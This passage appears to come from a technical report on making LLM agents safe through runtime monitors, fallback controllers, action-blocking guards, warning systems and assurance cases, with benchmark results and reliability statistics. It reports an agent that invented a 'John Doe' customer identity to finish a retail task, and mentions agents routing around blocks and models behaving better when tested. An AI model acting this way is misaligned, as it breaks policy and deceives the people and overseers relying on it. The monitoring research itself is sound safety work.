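This test is stricter than the automaton's test for live states, which requires only that some compliant continuation exists. The release rule's automaton is in a live state while the robot waits in a doorway, so it doesn't keep the robot out of doorways. The backward search keeps the robot out of any doorway it might not be able to leave. If people may step in front of and behind the robot at any moment, its exit is never guaranteed, so the search forbids every doorway. The hospital then has to add an assumption, for example that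 staff keep the space behind the robot clear for five seconds, which becomes part of premise 3.

Pandya and colleagues use a version of this idea for quantities such as distance or money. A margin ℓ(s) measures how far state s is from failure. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur from then on if the agent acts as well as possible:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

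If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable. Suppose a shopping agent must keep at least £800 in its user's account. The balance is £1,000, so the margin is £200, but the agent has placed a £300 order that it can't cancel. If no money comes in, V is −£100. A monitor that checked only the current balance would detect no violation, and blocking further purchases wouldn't prevent the failure.

Some fallback states are safe only for a while. A robot can wait in a bay for ten minutes with little risk, but not for three hours if it carries a medicine due at noon. Designers therefore need to set a time limit for each fallback state and a next step for when it runs out, such as calling the pharmacy.

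### Simplex and runtime assurance

Control engineers have a standard design for reaching a fallback state. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s under the name Simplex, and engineers also call the approach runtime assurance. A complex controller that nobody can verify does the ordinary work, and a simple, verified controller stands in reserve. ModelPlex's fallback follows the same pattern. In each control cycle:

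1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A decision program works out every state the system could be in one cycle later.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from all those states, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately, while it still can.

For the delivery robot, the language model is the complex controller. The simple controller could be a short program that shuts the drawers, brakes and drives to the nearest bay. Engineers can verify it because it doesn't have to handle medicine deliveries. They also need a rule for when the language model gets control back. Otherwise, the model might repeat the same dangerous command as soon as the robot leaves the bay.

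Pandya and colleagues train the reserve controller instead of writing it by hand. Their guardrail is a small, one-billion-parameter language model that learns from simulated outcomes to estimate V and choose a recovery action. They report that it reliably kept other language models from colliding or overspending in simulated driving and shopping. Training helps where nobody knows how to write the recovery by hand, but it gives up the main advantage of Simplex, because nobody has verified the trained controller.

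For an agent that handles refunds, doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, because a refund can usually wait until morning. The exception is when the block comes partway through an operation with several steps. The reserve controller for such an agent can be an ordinary program that stops further changes, completes or undoes the open operation, tells the customer that the case is still open and queues it for staff. Within one database, it can undo the steps by rolling back the transaction. Across several companies, it needs a compensating action, such as returning a payment, which can also fail. Changing the order of the steps often helps more. If an airline's agent books the new flight before it cancels the old one, a block in between leaves the passenger with two bookings instead of none.

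When a payment request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the money has moved, and trying again could pay the customer twice. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records a reservation before each call runs. If the outcome stays unknown, the reservation stays in place and the software doesn't repeat the call.

Waiting can also do harm in banking. Suppose a caller reports a stolen card, and the monitor blocks the agent from cancelling it because the caller hasn't yet proved who they are. While the agent waits, the thief can keep spending. A better fallback is a temporary freeze, which the bank can lift if the caller turns out to be an impostor.

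### The verifier tax

Stopping an agent safely still leaves the customer's request unfulfilled, so studies of blocking also measure the safe success rate. The best-known evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which uses τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer. The agent must follow a policy document and has tools for reading and changing a database. The benchmark counts a task as completed if the final database matches the expected one, so a run can succeed even if the agent broke the policy on the way, for example by changing an order before checking the customer's identity.

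Sah and colleagues tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. Each model attempted each task three times in each of three versions of the agent, for a total of 2,970 runs. In the plain version, the agent's calls ran immediately. In the other two, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that could reject a call and explain why. The verifier had only general instructions in one version and the policy's rules in the other. The agent could try up to three times per turn, after which its last proposal ran even if the verifier had rejected it.

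| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, verifier with rules | Completed safely, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The highest safe success rate in the study was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with the general verifier. Yet Sah and colleagues calculate that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Dantas and colleagues attribute this combination of low safe success and high interception to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block.

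The table suggests a different explanation, because safe success was just as rare without a verifier. More than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures in retail involved identifiers it had not obtained from the customer or the database. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's software accepted this made-up identity, and the agent used it to complete the task. A verifier would not have prevented this, because its instructions required it to approve every customer search, which an agent needs to establish who the customer is. The verifier could therefore catch nearly all the violations its instructions covered and still miss the most common one. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. Such a program would also have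 to accept identifiers that the customer supplies, or the agent could never make its first search.

Sah and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of airline tasks after an intervention and almost none in retail, but the retail figure comes from only three cases. Across both models, 18.7% of runs with a verifier rejection but no tool error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of runs with neither. The low recovery rate therefore mostly reflects how rarely these models completed any task. More attempts hardly helped agents that got stuck, as only one of the 28 runs in which the verifier rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason succeeded.

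The overhead that gives the study its name is clearer. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), although the planner used some of these. A monitor without a language model avoids most of this overhead.

### Blocking with other guards and models

Dantas and colleagues give the verifier-tax finding their lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated it. The finding comes from tests on small models, but size alone can't explain it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports tests on the same retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, which is smaller still. That model completed 11.3% of the tasks within the rules when nothing restricted it, 29.4% when AgentSpec rejected calls that broke a rule, and 42.1% with Agent-C, which makes the model generate a compliant call instead. Enforcement therefore raised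 compliant completion, the opposite of a tax, although the percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Sah and colleagues because these tests used a more capable model as the customer and a different definition of compliance.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested an even simpler guard on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The guard consists of four "gates", short programs that read the database before a change and reject the call, with a reason, if it breaks a particular rule. One gate checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, to compare a bare refusal with one that names the broken rule and gives a hint.

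| Guard | Model | Tasks | Completed without guard | Completed with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | GPT-5 | τ-bench retail | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Agent-C | GPT-5 | τ-bench airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| four gates | GPT-4o mini | τ²-bench airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| four gates | GPT-5.2 | τ²-bench airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| LeanGuard, bare refusal | five Qwen models | τ²-bench | 72.7% | 68.9% |
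| LeanGuard, refusal with reason | five Qwen models | τ²-bench | 72.7% | 70.9% |

The Agent-C rows count only tasks completed within the rules. The abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports a combined rise for GPT-5 from 66.1% to 70.6%, which is higher than the average of the two rows. When Agent-C rejects a call, GPT-5 must find a compliant alternative itself.

Blocking can raise task success because some mistakes are irreversible. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the policy forbids. The final database is then wrong, and the agent gets no error message. In the tests by Reddy and colleagues, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were silent in this way. A gate keeps the booking intact, so the agent can still do the right thing. GPT-4o mini's gain reappeared in a second set with three times as many runs. GPT-5.2's gain has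 not been replicated and could be close to zero.

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls and was right every time. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them were part of the correct solution. A set of gates brought no gain in retail, where the tools already enforce their own rules. On one airline task, the agent kept running into the same block and failed in all five runs. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested their gates on the same tasks, so it is unclear how well the gates would work on new ones.

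The results for LeanGuard show that the wording of a refusal matters. Bare refusals lowered task success by 3.8 percentage points, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Refusals that gave reasons caused a smaller drop, which could be due to chance, and agents that received them repeated blocked calls less often. These agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the refused action in only 9.1% of cases, compared with 5.5% after bare refusals. The rate is low partly because many of the refused actions should never have run at all, such as cancelling a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable.

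### Correcting the action

A corrective shield replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one instead of refusing it. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez) describes one for a simulated four-legged robot. A language model turns an English instruction into a command with fields for gait, speed, turning, crouching and jumping. The shield passes on safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones. One rule limits the speed to level 3 on slippery ground, so if the model outputs level 5, the shield can send level 3. A program computes the shield in advance by solving a game in which the environment may make the ground slippery at any moment. The game can also include assumptions, for example that the slope changes by at most two levels per step. A sudden drop would break that assumption, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

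Correction suits a walking robot better than a shop, because a slower walk is usually close to what the user wanted. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change to a refused call and proves that the policy allows the result. When applied to recorded runs, it found such a change for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the change sent a refund to the original payment method instead of the one the agent had chosen. The agents never received these corrections, so the experiment doesn't measure whether they help. Another example in the paper reduces a purchase of 70 units to 40 because only 40 remain in the budget. The policy allows this, but it doesn't help a customer who needs a 70-pound train ticket. The software should therefore propose such a change to the customer before making it.

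A shield can also secure liveness, which a monitor that only refuses actions cannot do. *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, reports that the institute is developing such shields for learned controllers and has begun to extend the work to LLM agents. One way to build such a shield is to search backward from the goal instead of from the fallback states, and to label each marked state with the maximum number of steps the robot could need to reach the goal from there. The shield lets the language model act freely within the marked states for, say, 40 actions. After that, it permits only actions that lower the number, and chooses one itself if the language model proposes none. This prevents the robot from circling the ward until its battery dies. But if the world model doesn't include lift failures, a broken lift still strands the robot.

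### Warnings in advance

A monitor that waits until just before a violation to act may have no good options left. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that puts water on to boil and then leaves to fetch a parcel. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. After nine minutes it has not broken this rule, but it may be too far away to get back in time.

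ProbGuard estimates this risk from recorded runs. It describes each step with a few predicates and counts how often one combination follows another. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of these, a probability of 16.85%. The software uses all these probabilities to compute the chance that the run will stay safe, and it intervenes if this chance falls below a threshold. It can halt the agent or prompt it to reconsider.

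ProbGuard's developers tested both responses on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| prompt to reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Prompting the agent cut unsafe runs by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks. Both figures are relative; in absolute terms, the agent still completed fewer than half of all tasks, and one run in seven was unsafe. Halting at the strictest threshold gave a lower measured rate of unsafe runs, but in at least 87% of runs the agent neither finished the task nor did anything that counted as unsafe. Halting also ends the run, so if the robot stops on the porch with the stove on, a later fire isn't counted. A low rate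 of unsafe runs therefore doesn't by itself establish premise 6.

The longest warnings come from a driving simulator whose controller contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one it came only 0.01 seconds ahead. Raising the threshold to 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds but set off an alarm in every safe scenario. These estimates are rough because each scenario had only 30 recorded runs, and the developers' own analysis requires at least 185 for a statistical guarantee.

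### Handing over to a person

Most designs hand the case to a person as a last resort. In one run described by Sah and colleagues, a customer asked for a refund on a ticket and insisted they had bought it ten hours earlier. The database showed that more than 24 hours had passed, so the verifier rejected the refund. The agent explained the rule, checked the date again when the customer objected, and finally transferred the case to staff. The benchmark counted this as a success, though nobody simulated what the staff did next.

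The other studies of LLM agents discussed here don't measure this either, because they use software to simulate the people. Research on driving gives some idea of the delays. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports on 26 drivers who were asked to take back control of a simulated car when nothing was urgent. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those who had been reading were slower and varied more. Even ProbGuard's best warning without false alarms would have come too late for the slowest of them. A design that relies on a person to prevent a collision therefore needs a controller that can keep the vehicle safe until that person is ready.

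Refunds allow more time, but the person has to know what they are approving. Sankar and colleagues tie each approval to one exact action, its amounts and the state of the database, and let the agent use it only once. If the order changes in the meantime, the agent has to ask again. The software must also hold back any related calls the agent issued at the same time, or one of them may issue the refund while the request for approval is still pending.

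If nobody is available to approve anything, the agent becomes much less useful. Sankar and colleagues tested this on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents that also contains ordinary tasks. The agents could read records, but no one had approved any changes. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.9% of cases instead of 57.9%, but the agents completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require a change, the completion rate stayed at about 75%.

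For the hospital, the number of requests matters as much as the time each one takes. With two identity checks, its robots would need help with about 3,900 deliveries a year, or nearly eleven a day. If staff take an hour to respond to one request in a hundred, perhaps at night, a robot will wait an hour about 39 times a year. The bays therefore have to be safe places for a robot to stand for an hour, and the pharmacy needs another way to deliver a medicine that can't wait.

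## How much testing and operating experience can show

Premises 2, 3 and 4 of the deployment argument, which concern the rules, the world model and the reading of predicates, need evidence from outside the model. The hospital has to run the robot, count the deliveries that go wrong, and work out how strongly a good record supports these premises.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. Then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean record becomes, and at one value of p its probability is exactly 5%:

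(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the real failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests of AI models. To show with 95% confidence that a model responds harmfully to fewer than 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 responses, none of them harmful.

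| Claim | Clean record needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| at most one failure in a million hours | 3 million hours | 3.4 years for 100 robots running without pause |
| at most 5 model errors in a billion steps | 600 million steps | 41 years at 73,000 deliveries a year, 200 steps each |
| at most one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342 years for 1,000 aircraft flying without pause |

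The second row uses the per-step error at which the Hε bound limits the risk added by the model to at most one in a million per delivery. Its 600 million steps make up 3 million deliveries, the same number needed to test directly for one harmful delivery in a million, so counting steps instead of deliveries does not reduce the testing needed. This figure applies only if errors are visible, meaning that a transition occurs that the model excludes. If the model gives a scan a 97% chance of success, confirming that probability to within 5 in a billion would take more than four quadrillion scans.

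Even a good robot can fail such a test. If its real rate is one failure in 10 million hours, ten times better than the first row requires, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3 million hours. After one failure, the hospital needs about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim.

The 3/n bound also holds only if someone notices every failure. The monitor's log doesn't show when the scanner accepts the wrong patient, so a nurse has to check each recipient independently. If the nurse misses one wrong delivery in ten, the bound rises to about 3.3/n.

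### Aircraft and cars

The best-known statement of these limits concerns aircraft software, which was commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), if an observer knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is one half. A 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

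Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testing soon reveals the faults that cause frequent failures, so later repairs remove faults that rarely cause them. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can predict how serious it will be.

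Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, for example that no one can demonstrate a failure probability below one in 100,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reject this reading because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They add that fast computers now allow very long simulated tests. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that judges the results does so correctly.

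*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

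The industry has since collected much of this evidence by carrying passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reached 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The results are strong for common harms. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison over the first 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark. A later comparison covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. Even 200 million miles without a death would only put an upper bound of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles on the rate, which is above the human figure.

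Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic therefore still holds, but companies used evidence about frequent, less serious harms to justify driving the miles that may eventually show how often the rare, serious ones occur. A hospital could do the same by counting wrong visits and rejected scans, which occur every day, as long as these have the same causes as the wrong releases it wants to prevent.

Simulation can speed up the search for rare events. *TeraSim* (2025) reports that about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic were enough to estimate that one open-source driving system crashes 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. But the simulator gave the driving software the true positions of surrounding objects, so the test does not cover perception errors. The test also needed few miles because the software crashed so often.

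### Combining proof with testing

A hospital usually knows something about the system before a trial begins. If engineers have proved the monitor's code correct, a trial without failures should count for more than it would for unknown software. Bayesian inference takes this prior knowledge into account by starting from a probability and updating it with the evidence. It normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the invented details of the prior.

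In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the software has no fault of this kind". The method then takes all the prior distributions that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the result.

Let θ be the starting probability that the robot's software has no fault that can cause a wrong release. The hospital wants to claim that such faults cause at most b wrong releases per delivery. The most pessimistic assumption is that, if the software does have faults, its failure rate is just above b, because those faults would be the hardest to detect. After n deliveries without a failure, the confidence in the claim is then at least

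θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With b at one in a million, this gives the following requirements:

| Starting probability of no fault | Clean deliveries for 95% confidence | Clean deliveries for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 million | 4.6 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million | 3.2 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million | 2.4 million |
| 95% | none | 1.7 million |

Compared with the rule of three, a starting probability of 90% cuts the testing by three quarters, but one of 50% barely reduces it. With a 90% start, most of the final confidence comes from the starting probability. One year at one hospital, or 73,000 clean deliveries, raises the probability only from 90% to 90.6%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method can make the amount of testing feasible for a vehicle if confidence in the vehicle is already fairly high.

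The method is more useful for deciding how fast to expand. If the starting probability is 90% and n deliveries have gone well, the chance that the next n bring no failure of this kind is at least 97%, for any n. Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer would put that chance at 50%. The hospital could therefore make each stage of the introduction as long as all the earlier stages together. The first stage has no record behind it, and its chance of bringing no such failure is only guaranteed to be at least 90%, so a nurse should stand beside the robot. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes published work that plans the introduction of self-driving cars in this way.

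Engineers need evidence for the 90% figure. Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs and good engineering practice are evidence that a program has no faults, not evidence for any particular failure rate. Engineers could therefore list the ways the proof might not apply, such as a wrong definition or a bug in the trusted base, and estimate the probability of each. They could also use the record of similar projects. For someone who starts with no opinion, n successes in n earlier projects make the probability of success in the next one (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight verified monitors that all turned out to be free of such faults would give exactly 90%, provided that the ninth project really resembles them. Such records hardly existed in 2011, when Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

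A scanner that sometimes misreads wristbands is not free of faults, so the assessor needs a different kind of starting statement for premise 4. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. Laboratory tests of the scanner could support such a statement, but a proof about the monitor could not.

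### What breaks the statistics for LLM agents

All these calculations assume that past and future deliveries come from the same source, but with an LLM agent that source changes often. The hospital needs 3.4 years of operation to support a claim of one failure in a million hours, and no LLM is likely to stay in service that long. A new model doesn't affect the proof about the monitor, but it can change how often the monitor's weak points lead to failures. Suppose a new model sends the robots to the wrong patient in one delivery in 50 instead of one in 200. With 100,000 deliveries a year and the same scanner, the expected number of wrong releases rises from 2.5 to 10 a year.

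Moving the robot to another ward raises the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that stays in one city while the seasons change. If an assessor has good reason to believe that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones, they can use conservative Bayesian inference to carry over part of the old evidence, so less new driving is needed. A hospital that moves its robot from a surgical ward to a children's ward would find that belief hard to defend, because children swap beds and pull off wristbands.

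Trials can also be too similar. A thousand deliveries to the same 30 patients test only 30 wristbands. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative method to cases where the result of one test changes the probability that the next will succeed.

The rule of three, like the guarantee of conformal prediction, fails when an adversary chooses the inputs. Kaur points out that a measured rate of harmful responses depends on how testers looked for harm and scored the answers, as well as on the model. A skilled attack can be far better evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. In Kaur's example of a rare harm, if an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, a single failed attempt is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts that draw no harmful response.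 An attack that works equally well on both kinds of model gives no evidence, however high its success rate. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

Rare situations cause trouble even without an attacker. If a fire alarm sounds during one delivery in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 deliveries has less than a 10% chance of including one, so the trial will probably not show how the robot responds. Such rare cases may cause the worst harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so an average over many small failures is a poor guide to the large ones.

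The records may also lack necessary detail. A monitor can fail by blocking a safe action or by permitting a dangerous one, and a log that contains only "failure" doesn't distinguish them. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even a detailed log doesn't record what would have happened if a blocked action had gone ahead. Someone has to reconstruct that from the data using a model.

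Benchmarks also contain errors. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark behind much of the evidence on blocking, reviewers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the kinds of error, which include answer keys that require the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it. An agent fails such a task if it obeys the policy, which is the behaviour a monitor enforces. Sah and colleagues used all 50 airline tasks to measure the verifier tax, so some of the low completion rates in their airline results may be due to the answer keys.

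### Reliability over repeated runs

An LLM agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next, so a single test run cannot show how consistent it is. An agent with an 80% success rate might always complete the same four tasks out of five, or it might have an 80% chance of completing any task on each run. In the second case, if the runs are independent, it completes a given task five times in a row only 33% of the time. A company can give the first kind of agent the tasks it handles well and keep the rest for staff, but this does not work for the second kind because it completes no task reliably.

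In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. They used 26 airline tasks, left after reviewers removed the faulty ones, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

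| Agent on the airline tasks | Average success | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ranked first for reliability | 83.1% | 0.77 |
| ranked second | 78.5% | 0.50 |
| ranked twelfth | 32.1% | 0.69 |

The agent in the last row is consistent mainly because it keeps failing, so consistency is useful only alongside the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA across two years of model releases. Most models handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. The newest models broke rules much less often. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which a monitor with access to the correct amount could block.

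GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out after this study, so its scores do not describe the current flagships. The size of the test also limits what it can show about safety. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, so even if none had a violation, the rule of three would only put the violation rate below 2.3%. The real bound is weaker because repeated runs of the same task are not independent. A language model judged the violations, which adds another source of error. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

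For an agent behind a correct monitor, inconsistency can't break the constraints, but it can lower the safe success rate and send the system to its fallback state more often. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measures that suit this case. Testers would report success across runs, how often the agent attempted a prohibited action, how often the system blocked it, and how long the agent took to reach safety. They would set a minimum standard for each measure before the runs begin. They would also keep the measures separate, because in a combined score good results on ordinary refunds could hide slow recovery from a failed one.

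Small differences in failure rate matter when agents handle many queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate from repeated runs by the expected number of queries. At a million queries a month, a model that fails once in 10,000 queries would have 100 failures, and one that fails once in 1,000 would have 1,000. Yet both could easily get a perfect score on a benchmark with a few hundred prompts.

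### How strong the published evidence is

In their review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues graded the field's main claims with GRADE, a method from medicine for rating how far one can trust a body of evidence. Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of four problems:

- weaknesses in the studies, such as results without confidence intervals
- studies that contradict each other
- tests in settings that differ from real use
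- too little data, often a single study

The lowest grade, Very Low, means the real figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one. The verifier tax, for example, loses three levels because the study gives no confidence intervals and covers only simulated customer service, and nobody has repeated it.

| Claim | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| no agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | one study of 16 agents | Moderate |
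| language models write LTL with valid syntax over 90% of the time | at least four studies | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL have the right meaning | one benchmark | Very Low |
| monitors reach 100% conformance in closed domains | two studies | Very Low |
| checks of workflow graphs find structural defects within a second | one study | Very Low |
| a probabilistic monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead | one study | Very Low |
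| blocking lowers the safe success rate | one study | Very Low |
| a model's criticism of its own plans improves them by about 20% | one study | Very Low |
| 86% of proof attempts succeed with one Dafny-based tool | one study | Very Low |

GPT-5.5's 93% on problems from the same benchmark already supports the grade for PDDL translation. The 100% conformance of monitors follows from a proof about recorded calls and fixed formulas, so the lowest grade is right only when that figure is used to predict how safe a monitored agent would be in a hospital. A claim graded Moderate may also be out of date, since the benchmark on which no agent scored above 60% dates from 2024.

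Dantas and colleagues report several weaknesses in their method. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low, and following that rule would lower every grade in the review by one level, leaving no claim above Low. The team could not combine the results statistically, because the studies measured different things, and it did not check whether researchers had left failures unpublished. One person selected the studies from a search in May 2026. In September, three of the authors screened the results of a repeated search and largely agreed, but they found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed and judged three of the 38 included studies to be off topic. No second person reread the full texts or repeated the data extraction.

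## Certification: who must be convinced, and of what

A hospital's managers decide whether a delivery robot runs, along with their insurer and, in some sectors, a public authority. The robot's developers may believe that all six premises hold, but the people deciding didn't build it and can't repeat every proof and trial. They need the evidence in a form they can check for mistakes, and usually a standard or law that defines how much evidence is enough.

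### Claims, evidence and defeaters

According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a claim in an assurance case states a property, such as "the train is safe". Evidence establishes facts that bear on the claim, and an argument connects the two. A side claim states an assumption the argument depends on. A defeater is a doubt or objection that challenges any of these.

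One example is the claim that the robot's scanner accepts at most one wrong patient in 200. The evidence is a trial with volunteers who wore the wrong wristbands. The argument is that the rate measured in the trial carries over to the ward, which depends on the side claim that the trial's wristbands resembled the ward's. A nurse's objection that the volunteers wore new wristbands, while patients shower in theirs, is a defeater for that side claim.

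Developers have an incentive to collect only favourable evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want them to record defeaters as well, and to base confidence on how many they have dealt with and how serious these were. Bloomfield and Rushby also treat the informal argument as an approximation to a valid proof, so the main claim must follow if everything beneath it is true. The deployment argument meets this test only with a side claim that its six premises cover every route to serious harm. Without that claim, a robot could satisfy all six premises and still give someone an infection from a dirty drawer.

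*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a developer three ways to handle a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the safety case. The developer can refute it, change the system to reduce its effect, or record it as a residual doubt that somebody must accept before deployment. If a serious doubt remains and nobody can reduce it, the case has failed. The paper's example is a claim that monitoring detects every new cyber attack within a day. For illustration, the paper assumes that the remaining doubt is minor because it concerns how fast staff detect an attack, not whether they detect it.

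### A case for the delivery robot

The main claim in this short case is that the robot may deliver medicines on one surgical ward for a year, with a nurse within call, because the remaining risk is below a limit the hospital has set.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In the model, no permitted sequence breaks the rules | a search of every reachable state | the model treats a remote override as permitted | refuted: engineers removed the override and ran the search again |
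| 2. The rules capture what must not happen | a hazard analysis with nurses and pharmacists | no rule covers a late dose | reduced: the pharmacy gets an alarm 30 minutes before a dose is due |
| 3. The model covers the ward | a month of observation, with each surprise checked against the covered states | patients could swap beds in the two seconds after a scan | accepted by the head nurse as a residual doubt |
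| 4. The robot reads the predicates correctly | a trial with wrong patients | staff may mix up wristbands at admission | reduced: the robot also asks for the date of birth |
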